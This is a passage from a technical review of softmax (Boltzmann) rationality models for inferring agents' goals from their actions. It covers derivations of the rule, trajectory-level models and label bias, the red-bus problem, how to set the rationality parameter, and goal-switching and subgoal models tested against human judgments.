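*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives the rule from limits on the agent's ability to work out what to do. Without deliberating, the agent would act according to default probabilities $p_0$, and departing from them takes effort. Ortega and Braun assume that the effort of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on the probability of what remains, that reaching a less probable outcome takes more effort, and that the effort of successive steps adds up. Only a logarithm meets these conditions. Narrowing four equally likely moves to one therefore takes twice as much effort as narrowing them to two.

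If *U* is the gain from each action, the agent chooses *p* to maximise its expected gain minus its average information cost:

$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a) - \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

To find the best *p*, let $p^*(a) = p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}/Z$, where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this turns the whole expression into

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log Z - \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{p^*(a)}\Big)$$

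The remaining sum is zero when *p* equals $p^*$ and positive otherwise, so $p^*$ is the best choice. If the default is uniform, $p^*$ is the softmax rule. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) cites this result as a theoretical justification for modelling people this way. (Developers who train language models with a penalty for drifting from an earlier model use an objective of the same form.) In this derivation, a higher β means that thinking takes less effort, and when β is zero the agent follows its default.

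Ortega and Braun acknowledge that an agent that worked out the best trade-off between gain and effort would be solving a harder problem than one that ignored the effort and looked for the best action. They answer that the agent tries out options at random until its time runs out and then takes the best one it has found, without reasoning about its limits. The parameter β corresponds to the number of tries.

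The softmax rule only loosely matches an agent that considers a few random moves and takes the best. On the grid, such an agent heading for A will go east 68% of the time if it considers four moves, possibly with repeats, and 76% of the time if it considers five. The softmax with β at 1 gives 71%. But the sampling agent only ranks its moves, so it would err just as often if a wrong step were worse by 20 instead of 2, while the softmax agent would then hardly ever err.

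Ortega and Braun find a closer match in a standard psychological model of choice between two options, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches the threshold for one option. This model gives the same choice probabilities as theirs, with β proportional to decision time. The information-cost argument is therefore a testable claim about agents. It implies, for example, that people make fewer errors when they have longer to decide.

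### Single actions or whole trajectories

The four derivations don't specify whether the rule applies to the next action, as in Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood, or to a complete trajectory, as in Ziebart and colleagues' model. The most likely route can differ between the two versions.

Suppose an agent can turn left onto a single route that takes 4 minutes, or right onto a road that later forks into two routes of 3.5 minutes each. Each minute lowers the agent's utility by 1, and β is 1.

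| Route | Minutes | Softmax at each junction | Softmax over whole routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Right, then left at the fork | 3.5 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Right, then right at the fork | 3.5 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

At the first junction, the action-level rule compares 4 minutes with 3.5 and gives the right turn a probability of 62%. The two faster routes split that 62%, so the slowest route is the most probable. Ziebart and colleagues attribute such results to routes competing only at the junction where they part, a problem known as *label bias*.

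The two rules also lead to different beliefs about the agent's goal. Suppose the observer initially considers a second goal equally likely, and this goal can be reached by one route to the left and one to the right, both equally long. A left turn then lowers the probability of the original goal from 50% to 43% under the action-level rule, and to 32% under the trajectory-level rule.

An observer can also get the trajectory-level probabilities one step at a time by changing the action values. With β at 1 and no chance in the outcomes, it replaces the value of the best continuation from a state with

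$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp\big(r(s,a) + V(s')\big)$$

where *r* is the reward for the action and *s′* is the state it leads to. A road that forks into two equally good routes is now worth log 2, or 0.69, more than either route alone. In the example, the right turn is worth −2.81 instead of −3.5, and its probability rises to 77%, the sum of the two faster routes in the last column. Van der Laan and colleagues explain that this formula also describes a random-utility agent that expects new disturbances later. Such an agent gains from having a choice at the fork, because it can take whichever route appeals to it more when it gets there.

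The usual action-level rule makes the stranger assumption that an agent which errs now will act perfectly from the next step on. Cundy and Filan describe a *self-consistent* alternative, in which the action values account for the agent's own future errors. An agent following this rule would avoid a short path along a cliff edge if it expected to slip. A problem can have more than one self-consistent solution, but this caused Cundy and Filan no difficulties in practice.

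The whole-trajectory model predicts the taxi data better than the action-level one. Trips that Ziebart and colleagues held back from training had an average log-probability of −6.85 under their whole-trajectory model and −7.91 under the action-level one, so a typical trip was nearly three times as probable under their model. This improvement matters more for Bayesian inference than the small gain in predicting the most likely route, because Bayes' rule uses the probabilities. Some of the improvement may come from restricting their model to reasonably good routes, which leaves fewer alternatives to share the probability.

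Without such a restriction, the trajectory-level rule can fail. On the open grid with β at 1, each extra step divides a route's weight by 2.7 but multiplies the number of routes by almost four, so the total weight of all routes is infinite. The rule works there only if β is at least log 4, about 1.39. When actions have uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour.

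### The red bus and the blue bus

Another difficulty with counting whole routes is that the result depends on how many similar routes there are. The economist Gérard Debreu identified the general problem in 1960, in a criticism of Luce's theory. In the version in *Debreu’s choice model*, a traveller can go by car or by blue bus. Suppose she takes each half the time, and the bus company then adds a red bus, identical except for its colour. She should still take the car half the time and divide the rest between the buses. But under Luce's rule, the odds of the car against the blue bus must stay at one to one, so she would take the car and each bus a third of the time. This property, that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, is called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

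McFadden regarded this as the main drawback of Luce's model. He showed that a different formula for turning average values into probabilities would not help, because any rule that uses those values alone ignores how similar the options are. The random-utility derivation wrongly assumes that the disturbances are independent. Whatever puts the traveller off the red bus, such as heavy traffic or a crowded stop, probably puts her off the blue one too. If the disturbances for the two buses are strongly correlated, the car keeps nearly half the trips, but the calculation is harder.

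The information-cost version can avoid this problem through the choice of default, $p_0$. If $p_0$ is one half for the car and a quarter for each bus, and all three options have equal value, the agent chooses with those same probabilities. Ortega and Braun reply to the objection similarly, noting that a new option may change the default and β. Their reply is incomplete without a rule for setting the default, because a default chosen after observing the choices could fit any set of them.

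In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay derive such a rule from a model of an agent that must spend effort to learn what its options are worth. The agent's choice probabilities depend on its prior beliefs as well as on the true payoffs. An agent that already knows the buses are equally good has no reason to study them separately, so it treats them as one option.

Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, instead split the choice into two stages. The agent picks an attribute, such as travelling by bus, and then picks one of the options that have it. Suppose the bus attribute has a weight of 3 and the train attribute a weight of 2. With one bus and one train, the agent takes the train 40% of the time, and adding two more buses doesn't change this. Under Luce's rule, with a weight of 3 for each bus, the train's share would fall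 to 18%. Gul and colleagues stress that the relevant attributes depend on the person choosing. For someone who cares only about colour, a red bus and a red train might be the duplicates.

The same problem arises when an observer infers goals, because the inference depends on how the actions are listed. On the grid, a first step east raises the belief in A from 50% to 62%. If the programmer lists "north" twice, perhaps as a walk and a slightly slower walk with the same value, both versions serve only goal B. A step east then becomes less likely under B, so the same step raises the belief in A to 68%.

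### Similar trajectories

For robots, near-duplicates are the normal case. An arm can carry a mug to a table along endlessly many paths that differ by a millimetre, and some kinds of path have far more neighbours than others. A path that squeezes between two obstacles has few. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that the trajectory-level softmax therefore gives too much probability to crowded regions. Their correction divides each trajectory's weight by the total similarity between it and all the others:

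$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp(R(\xi))}{\int s(\xi, \xi')\, d\xi'}$$

Here ξ is a trajectory and *s* measures how similar two trajectories are in features such as length or distance from an obstacle. Suppose one route passes an obstacle on the left and three nearly identical routes pass it on the right, all equally good. The ordinary rule gives the left route a probability of 25%. The correction divides the weight of each right-hand route by three, so the left route gets 50%.

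Bobu and colleagues tested this prediction on 77 people recruited online. One group chose between equally short left and right routes on a grid, and 47.5% went left. The other group had two more right-hand routes to choose from. The ordinary rule predicted that 23% of this group would go left, and the corrected rule predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differed significantly from the ordinary rule's prediction but not from the corrected rule's. However, this group had only 37 people, and a 95% interval around the figure runs from roughly 25% to 57%. The study is therefore good evidence that similar options share their probability, but weak evidence that they share it exactly as the correction specifies.

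Bobu and colleagues then used simulated demonstrations to test how well each model infers preferences. Each model did better on demonstrations generated by its own rule, so the correction helps only to the extent that people choose the way it assumes. In the simulations, an observer using the ordinary rule learned too little from a demonstration that lay among many similar trajectories, because its probability was low under every reward that favoured it. Demonstrations with few neighbours had too much influence. In one case, the observer reached a confident and correct conclusion while nearly ignoring two demonstrations from the crowded region. If the misleading demonstrations had been the isolated ones, the observer would have been just as confident in a wrong conclusion.

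In the last test, 12 people guided a robot arm to show it how to carry a coffee mug, for example while keeping the mug away from a laptop. A program can't consider every path of a seven-jointed arm, so it compares each demonstration with a random sample of paths. Bobu and colleagues measured how much the inferred preferences varied between samples. On the laptop task, the corrected rule gave more consistent results with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but the advantage disappeared at 300. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the ordinary rule was more consistent, which they suggest was because a few isolated demonstrations dominated its conclusions every time. They could not check which rule was more accurate, because they did not know the participants' true preferences.

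## How should the rationality parameter be set?

With β set to 1, three steps east on the grid raised the observer's belief in A from 50% to 95%. The same steps would give a different final belief with another value of β.

| β | Chance that an agent heading for A steps east | Belief in A after two steps east | Belief in A after three steps east |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
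| 3 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.999 |

The first two steps are good moves for either goal, so they cannot raise the belief in A above 0.80, however large β is. The third step is a mistake for an agent that wants B, and it adds 2β to the log-odds of A, or 0.5, 2 and 6 for the three values in the table. So β mainly sets how much the observer infers from an apparent mistake.

### False certainty and wasted evidence

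Suppose agents on this grid follow the softmax rule with β = 1. An agent heading for B makes the wrong third step about one time in ten, and of the agents that go east three times, one in 20 wants B. An observer that assumes β = 3 expects this mistake only once in 400 choices. After three steps east, it therefore gives B about one chance in 1,600, and if it acts on that belief, it will be wrong about 80 times as often as it expects.

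Later steps can correct the error. If the agent turns north after its slip and keeps going, the same observer's belief in A drops to 0.89 after one step and 0.02 after two. But the observer may act on the wrong belief before then. A robot, for instance, might already have moved to block the way to B.

If β is set too low, the observer learns too little from each action. With β at 0.25, its belief in A is only 0.68 after three steps and 0.80 after the fourth, when the agent reaches A. A monitor that intervenes only once belief reaches 0.95 would not have intervened by then.

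### Why β has no natural scale

In the softmax rule, β appears only as a multiplier of the action values, so doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. From choices alone, we can therefore infer only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the softmax rule from a set of axioms and points out that no such derivation fixes β. If the agent is minimizing time, a β of 1 with time in minutes is the same assumption as a β of 1/60 with time in seconds, so any choice of β must be stated with its unit.

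*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games. An analyst who assumes the wrong level of randomness will infer rewards that are systematically too large or too small.

In goal inference, the programmer usually removes the ambiguity by choosing the cost of a step. This works only if costs are in the same unit for every candidate goal. If the programmer sets the penalty per step to 2 for goal A and 1 for goal B, the observer in effect assumes a β twice as high for agents that want A. After one step east, its belief in A then rises to 0.68 instead of 0.62, although nothing about the agent has changed.

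When the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a cup's distance from a table and from a laptop, the weights need a common scale too. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) fixes the length of the weight vector at one so that β is comparable across rewards. For the same reason, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses payoffs as multiples of a fixed number of tokens before comparing β across games.

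Even with a common unit, a well-measured β from one task may not work in another, because β depends partly on the task. An agent that picks the best of a few random moves makes mistakes equally often no matter how much reward they lose, so the β that best describes it falls to a tenth of its value when each mistake loses ten times as much. The same person may also be careful in one task and hurried in another.

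### Treating β as unknown

Instead of choosing one value, the observer can put probabilities on several and update them along with the goals:

$$b_t(\beta,g) \propto P(a_t \mid s_t,\beta,g)\; b_{t-1}(\beta,g)$$

Suppose the observer knows that the agent wants A and considers β values of 0.25, 1 and 3 equally likely. If the agent's first step is north, which is a mistake, the probability that β is 3 falls from 33% to under 1%, and the probability that it is 0.25 rises to 69%.

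Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use this update in a small drone that must cross a room without hitting a person walking there. They interpret β as the drone's confidence in its model, not as a trait of the person. Someone who swerves may be sensibly avoiding an obstacle that is missing from the model, but whether or not the swerve is rational, the drone's predictions have become less reliable. A lower β spreads the predicted positions over more of the room, so the drone gives the person more space.

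The robot keeps probabilities for about ten values of β, few enough to update in real time. Between observations, it moves them slightly back towards equal, so that older steps count for less and its confidence can recover once the person behaves predictably again.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone crossed the same space. They compared the adaptive robot with two others, one with β fixed at 0.05 and one with β fixed at 10.

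- When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three robots performed similarly.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance. Both of the others came closer to the person, and both took longer to reach their destination.
- When people visited two known goals and then returned to their starting point, which was not on the robot's list, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot finished several seconds sooner.

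These results favour adapting β over fixing it at an extreme. Fisac and colleagues did not test a moderate constant, such as 1, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit a well-chosen fixed value would have given.

### When the true goal is not on the list

The walk back to the starting point is an example of the missing-goal problem. The posterior sums to one even when every candidate goal is wrong, so one of them may get nearly all the probability only because the others fit even worse.

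Suppose the agent on the grid wants to reach a square at (3,−6), which is not among the observer's candidate goals. It takes three steps east and then six steps south. With β fixed at 1, the observer's belief in A is 0.95 after the third step, rises to 0.97 on the first step south, and stays there as the agent walks farther from A. The later steps south are equally improbable mistakes whether the goal is A or B, so they don't change the observer's belief.

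An observer that also infers β can tell from the drop in its estimate that neither candidate goal explains the walk well. If it starts with equal belief in β values of 0.25, 1 and 3, it assigns 69% probability to β = 3 after the three steps east, but 99% to β = 0.25 by the end of the walk. Its belief in A has also dropped to 71% by then, which is still too high for a goal the agent never wanted.

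*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern with a simulated robot arm. A person steers the arm from a keyboard, and the robot adds its own movement towards the goal it thinks the person has. When the arm moved towards a goal that was not on the robot's list, the probability the robot assigned to one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1. A robot that acted on this probability alone would have taken over completely and gone to the wrong place. But the estimate of β stayed low for every listed goal.

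They estimate β separately for each goal from how much extra cost the movement has incurred per time step, compared with the best route to that goal. If even the most likely goal has a low β, the robot leaves the person in control. In a study with 11 users, people attempting unlisted tasks made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys with this method than with one that assumed a β of 1. It did about as well as no assistance, which is the most one can expect from a robot that doesn't know the task. (The robot can then ask for demonstrations and add the new goal to its list.)

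However, the value of β alone does not show why it is low. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very clumsy user with a listed goal can look like a skilled user with a new one. Bobu and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a robot mistakes behaviour aimed at an unlisted objective for slightly noisy pursuit of a listed one. They expect this error to become more common as the list grows, because some listed objective will nearly fit the behaviour.

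Sometimes there is no warning. The woman heading for the lift beyond the library takes an efficient route to the library until she passes it, so the inferred β will rise with every step up to that point.

### Fitting β to each kind of evidence

Another approach is to measure β in advance. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues give people a known reward function, ask them to act on it, and choose the β that makes their responses most probable. They estimate β separately for three kinds of feedback: demonstrating a route, choosing the better of two routes, and stopping a robot at the best moment. Demonstrating a route through a maze is harder than comparing two finished routes, so one value of β is unlikely to suit both.

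The simulations used a 10-by-10 grid of coloured squares, with a hidden reward for each colour. When simulated people followed the softmax rule, a β fitted on four known rewards, with five responses to each, worked about as well as the true value. A default β of 1 did much worse when the people were noisier than that value implies. Setting β too low did little harm, and the paper advises erring on that side.

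Part of its argument for this is sound. When a person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows, as it did for the third step east. But a wrong reward can explain a perfect choice better than the true reward does. For example, a first step east is a perfect move towards B, yet A explains it better at every β above zero. The paper's claim that the true reward is always among the best explanations of perfect choices, whatever β the observer assumes, is therefore not true in general.

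The advice also depends on how the paper scores success. Its main measure, regret, is 0 if a program that follows the inferred reward does as well as one that knows the true reward, and 1 if it does no better than chance. An uncertain belief can score well on this measure if it leans toward the true reward. When Ghosal and colleagues instead measured how close the inferred reward was to the true one, underestimating β made the inference less accurate. A low β also delays the inference, which matters for a monitor that must reach a conclusion before the agent arrives.

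They then simulated people who made systematic errors. For people who were short-sighted or paid too much attention to the most intense moment of a route, fitting β lowered regret, but it often remained much higher than for an observer that knew the exact bias. When people had both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for the observer that knew the biases. Fitting β did not help for people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about the outcomes of their moves.

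The failures had two causes. Under optimism, the best-fitting β varied widely between rewards, so a value measured on known rewards did not carry over to the unknown one. And when a bias was strong, the behaviour fitted every candidate reward about equally well. Adjusting β cannot help then, because β affects how strongly the observer reacts to the evidence but not which reward the evidence favours.

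In a study with seven people, fitting β gave better results than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were already close to perfect. Demonstrating routes was harder because participants worked under time pressure, with a marker that kept sliding if they pressed nothing, whereas they could compare routes at leisure. The advantage of fitting β was clearest when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). A program that assumes people are equally reliable at every kind of feedback may keep requesting the kind they give least reliably.

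This calibration method requires people to pursue a reward assigned to them. Ghosal and colleagues recognise that this may be difficult outside the laboratory. An agent that doesn't want its intent known also has no reason to cooperate.

### A different β in different places

A driver may be reliable on an empty motorway and erratic at a busy roundabout. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the single β with a function of the state, so that a trajectory ξ has probability

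$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{s \in \xi} \beta(s)\, C(s)\Big)$$

where *C(s)* is the cost of passing through state *s*. The scale problem now arises at every state, because a low β and a low cost have exactly the same effect. The formula even predicts that people will be drawn to the places where they are clumsiest, since those places count as cheap. Lerner's remedy is to observe several people who share a goal but differ in skill, so that whatever they have in common can be attributed to the cost.

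Lerner planned to test this on recordings of 88 people playing a cooperative cooking game, and to compare how well the two models infer goals from the first 25%, 50% and 75% of a route, but he did not run those experiments. The only result is that the program recovered the settings used to generate the behaviour of simulated agents that followed the model exactly. This work therefore provides no evidence that a state-dependent β describes people better.

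*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) gives better evidence that letting skill vary by state can be useful. Its model assumes that each demonstrator acts well with a probability that depends on the state and otherwise moves at random, rather than following a softmax. In one simulation, an agent had to unlock a door, pass through a gap in a strip of lava and reach a green square. Each of three demonstrators was expert at one task and acted almost randomly in the other two. A program that learned which demonstrator was good at which task earned an average reward of 0.70, against 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When all three were expert at everything, it earned 0.89 against their 0.94. In the paper's other three experiments, two of which used human data, letting skill vary by state brought no improvement.

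Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each judgement. They train a language model on choices between pairs of answers, three-quarters of which favour an answer that reflects a known cognitive bias. A second language model estimates how likely each choice is to be biased, and the program sets β near zero for choices that are probably biased. The trained model answered 67.6% of test questions correctly, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.7% after training with a fixed β. None of the four fixed values they tried helped, because lowering β for every choice weakens the evidence from unbiased choices as well as biased ones. The gain depended on how well the second model detected the bias. It exceeded 80 percentage points for all 21 biases that the second model recognised more than 85% of the time,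 and was at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time.

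## What if the agent changes its goal, and do people infer goals this way?

An agent on the grid takes three steps east, as if to A, and then turns north towards B. The agent may have changed its goal, but an observer that assumes one lasting goal must treat some of these steps as mistakes, and if it also infers β, it will conclude that the agent is erratic. Baker and colleagues begin their 2009 paper with a woman who is walking down the street, then suddenly turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically, may have decided to go somewhere else, or may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Each explanation corresponds to a different model of goals, and they test which model best predicts what people infer.

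### Letting the goal change

In the *switching model*, the agent may change its goal before any step, with a small probability γ. A change means a fresh draw from the candidate goals according to their priors, so the agent sometimes draws the goal it already had. The observer updates its belief in two stages. It first allows for a change:

$$\tilde b_t(g) = (1-\gamma)\, b_{t-1}(g) + \gamma\, P(g)$$

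where $P(g)$ is the prior. It then multiplies by the likelihood of the action, as before, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$b_t(g) \propto P(a_t \mid s_t, g)\; \tilde b_t(g)$$

When γ is 0, the first stage leaves the belief unchanged, so the update is the same as for a fixed goal. When γ is 1, the first stage replaces the belief with the prior, so only the latest action counts. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) defines γ slightly differently, as the probability of moving to a *different* goal. With three goals, earlier actions then have no effect on the inference about the current goal when γ is two-thirds, because the agent is equally likely to have any of the three goals at the next step.

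The table shows the belief in A for the agent that turns north, with β at 1 and equal priors.

| Steps seen | γ = 0 (fixed goal) | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 (last action only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three east | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Three east, one north | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Three east, two north | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Three east, three north | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The difference between the first two columns grows with the length of the walk. Suppose a long approach has given A log-odds of 10, and each step back then adds 2 in favour of B. The fixed-goal observer needs six steps back before it favours B, while the observer with γ at 0.1 needs two, because the first stage caps its belief in A at 0.95 before each step.

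The disadvantage is that good evidence fades too. If, after the three steps east, the agent's next ten steps were equally likely under both goals, a fixed-goal observer would stay at 0.95, while the observer with γ = 0.1 would drift down to 0.65.

An observer can also look back over a whole path and infer what the agent wanted at an earlier moment. It combines its belief at that moment with the probability of the later steps under each goal the agent might have had then. After all six steps, the fixed-goal observer gives A a probability of 7% at every point on the path, because it assumes the goal never changed. An observer that allows goal changes, with γ at 0.1, gives A a probability of 54% at the third step. It gave 94% at the time, but the steps north make it more likely that the agent wanted B all along and the third step east was a slip.

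### Subgoals

In the *subgoal model*, the agent plans from the start to pass through an intermediate point on the way to its final goal, like the woman who posted a letter without changing her mind about where she was going. The observer gives such plans a prior probability κ and divides it among the possible intermediate points. When κ is zero, the model is again the fixed-goal model.

Goal switching and subgoals can explain a single detour about equally well, but they lead to different predictions. If a woman walks home from the office past the market because she briefly changed her mind, she has no particular reason to do so tomorrow. If she shops there, she will probably pass it again, even when she sets out from the doctor's surgery.

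With enough subgoals, an observer could explain any path exactly, including every random wobble. But each particular subgoal has a low prior probability, so under Bayes' rule the observer accepts one only if it makes the path much more probable.

### Testing the models on people

Baker and colleagues compared the models with human judgments in three experiments. Participants watched animated dots, described to them as intelligent aliens, move through small mazes. In the first experiment they judged where the alien was heading, in the second where it had been heading earlier, and in the third which route it would take next time. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings. The last-action rule, which is the switching model with γ set to 1, assumes that the alien wants whatever it has just moved towards.

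| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Switching | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last action only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The first experiment had 16 participants and 99 animations, on a grid 17 squares wide and nine high with three marked goals. A wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood in the way. Each animation stopped partway, and participants chose the most likely goal and rated the others relative to it. The correlations come from cross-validation, which scores each model on data left out of the fitting, so the switching model did not do better merely because it had an extra parameter.

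Its lead over the last-action rule is statistically significant (p = 0.032) but tiny. All four models made similar predictions on most of the animations, because an alien walking straight to a goal doesn't distinguish them. The trials that do are those in which the alien walked around the wall even though the gap offered a shortcut to B. By the tenth step, its latest moves suited A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, consistent with remembering the missed shortcut, whereas the last-action rule gave the two about equal probability.

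In some of these animations, the agent's next step was clearly towards B, and people changed their answer to B at once. The fixed-goal model still favoured A, and the subgoal model moved only weakly towards B. Only the switching model matched people's answers at both steps. This is better evidence for the switching model than the overall correlation is, though it comes from a small part of the experiment.

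The fixed-goal model can explain a detour only as error, so it fit best with a low β of 0.5. The switching model fit best with β at 2 and γ at 0.25. Taken literally, that γ means an alien reconsiders its goal about every fourth step, on paths of no more than 16 steps. People may not believe this. The same value would fit if they gave more weight to recent moves, although they did not have to remember earlier ones, because each alien left a visible trail.

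In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and then a mark at an earlier point on it, and rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at that point. The fixed-goal and subgoal models were bound to do badly, because they give the same answer at every point on a path. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the question may also have suggested to people that the goal had changed. The best γ rose to 0.65 and the best β fell to 0.5, so neither is a fixed property of human observers. One possible reason for the change is that the instructions for this experiment described scientists as unsure how the aliens decide where to go.

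The third experiment reversed the ranking. Its 23 participants watched up to four routes by the same alien to a single marked goal, then rated which of two routes it would take from a new starting point, a direct one or a longer one through a possible subgoal. People expected the longer route when the alien had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through the same square, but not when a wall explained the bend in its path. They became more confident as they saw more routes, and when the detour was larger.

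The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The switching model had to be extended to make any prediction here, and the extended version represented past detours as arbitrary changes of mind and predicted more of them. The subgoal model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with people's ratings, but this reflects the pattern across trials more than the strength of belief, because Baker and colleagues rescaled the model's log-odds before comparing them with the ratings.

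So people seemed to think in terms of changing goals in two experiments and subgoals in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose whichever kind of goal best explains all the behaviour they have seen. In each experiment, the model that matched people best also made the aliens' paths most probable. This supports the suggestion, but with only three experiments the pattern could be a coincidence.

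### What agreement with people can show

The correlations show that inverse planning predicts what people conclude about an agent's intent, but none of these experiments measured whether those conclusions were right. Baker and colleagues chose each alien's destination and path, so no real agent was pursuing a goal with its own habits and errors. If people share a mistaken idea of how agents behave, a model that reproduces their judgments will include the same mistake.

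The results also don't show how people reach their conclusions. People may apply a theory of how rational agents act, or they may imagine themselves in the alien's place and use their own ability to plan. Baker and colleagues point out that their models are compatible with both accounts. The data are also averages over participants, and a model can match an average even if few individuals reason in the way it describes.

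The mazes were tiny, and the first two experiments showed people all the candidate goals. In *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues examined whether the same reasoning could work on larger problems. They prove that an observer can find the most probable goals efficiently in the fixed-goal, switching and subgoal models. But if the agent may pursue several goals at once, like a parent who cooks while keeping a child amused, the problem becomes *NP-hard*. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can then solve every case, even when the observer has seen only one action. The problem remains manageable if the number of simultaneous goals is small. These proofs take the probability of each action under each goal as given, so they don't cover the planning needed to compute it.

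### Later tests with human observers

Researchers have since repeated the comparison in richer settings, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did for agents with limited planning. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), people watched an agent solve puzzles with locked doors, keys and hidden objects. A Bayesian model fitted their judgments of the agent's goals and beliefs much better than models that left out the agent's mental states or plans.

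*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) used coloured blocks instead of mazes. In some trials, sixty people saw an agent's action and judged which of two final arrangements it intended. In others, they inferred its actions. A planning-based model's predictions correlated with their judgments at 0.88, significantly better than simpler rules. The goal trials used only nine distinct problems, so the result covers a small range of behaviour.

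Other work suggests that human observers consider costs that are absent from mazes. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) asked 481 people to judge how much someone wanted a food, and 237 people to judge both the desire and the physical effort involved. As usual, people inferred a stronger desire when someone ate the food, especially if getting it took more effort. The relationship between the people sharing the food also mattered. When two people bit from the same burrito, observers were more likely to infer that the utensils were far away if the relationship was formal. Sharing a burrito with a distant acquaintance is awkward, so getting utensils must have been difficult. An observer that counted only walking distance would miss this inference. Inverse planning can account for it by adding social discomfort to the costs, but someone must then specify how large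 that discomfort is.

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) question whether people think about goals at all in routine situations. People don't need to wonder where a pedestrian is going to predict that she will wait for the green light and then cross. Their method uses a language model to write short programs that would reproduce the observed behaviour, then computes each program's probability with Bayes' rule. Instead of a softmax, it assigns a fixed high probability to the action a program predicts and divides the rest equally among the other actions.

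This method predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than its competitors, one of which used inverse planning, and it predicted human players' moves about as well as other people did. But in one of the two simulated environments, ten hand-written programs had generated the behaviour, which favours a method that searches for programs. The results also cover only prediction of the next action. A script for crossing the road predicts the pedestrian's next step without identifying her destination, so it can't replace inverse planning when the observer needs to know her intent.

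### Learning when goals change

A constant γ implies that the agent is equally likely to change its goal at every step, whatever has happened to it. Real changes often have causes: a mouse that has just drunk is more likely to stop looking for water. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, therefore replace γ with a small recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the trajectory from step to step. The network gives each of *K* intentions a weight $f_k$, and the observer multiplies this by the softmax probability of the action:

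$$P(z_t = k \mid \text{trajectory}) \propto f_k(h_t)\; P(a_t \mid s_t, r_k)$$

Here $z_t$ is the intention at step *t*, $h_t$ is the history up to and including that step, and $r_k$ is the reward function for intention *k*. The program also has to learn the reward functions. It alternates between estimating which intention the agent had at each step and refitting the network and the reward functions to those estimates. The researchers choose *K*, and they name the intentions after inspecting them.

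The first test of the model used a simulated agent that heads for one corner of a 5-by-5 grid and sometimes gives up and goes to the opposite corner. Each time the agent meets a barrier, its chance of giving up rises by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90%. The model predicted unseen trajectories better than four alternatives, and the probability it assigned to the agent having given up tracked the hidden count of barriers. It also recovered the reward for giving up most accurately, with an error of 5.60 against 6.12 for a model whose switching has no memory. For the original goal, however, a method that assumed a single unchanging reward had an error of 2.06, lower than the new model's 2.40, although the paper's text says the new model had the lowest error for both.

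The second test used recordings of ten thirsty mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 positions, where they could collect water at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions (*K* = 3), the model found one that led to the water, one that led back to the entrance and one with no clear target, which Sheng and colleagues call exploration. The average log-probability of unseen moves was −0.65, against −0.73 for an earlier method whose memory covers only a fixed number of past steps, so a typical move was about 8% more probable under the new model. With only one intention, the new model scored −0.87, so allowing several intentions improved the predictions more than improving the memory did.

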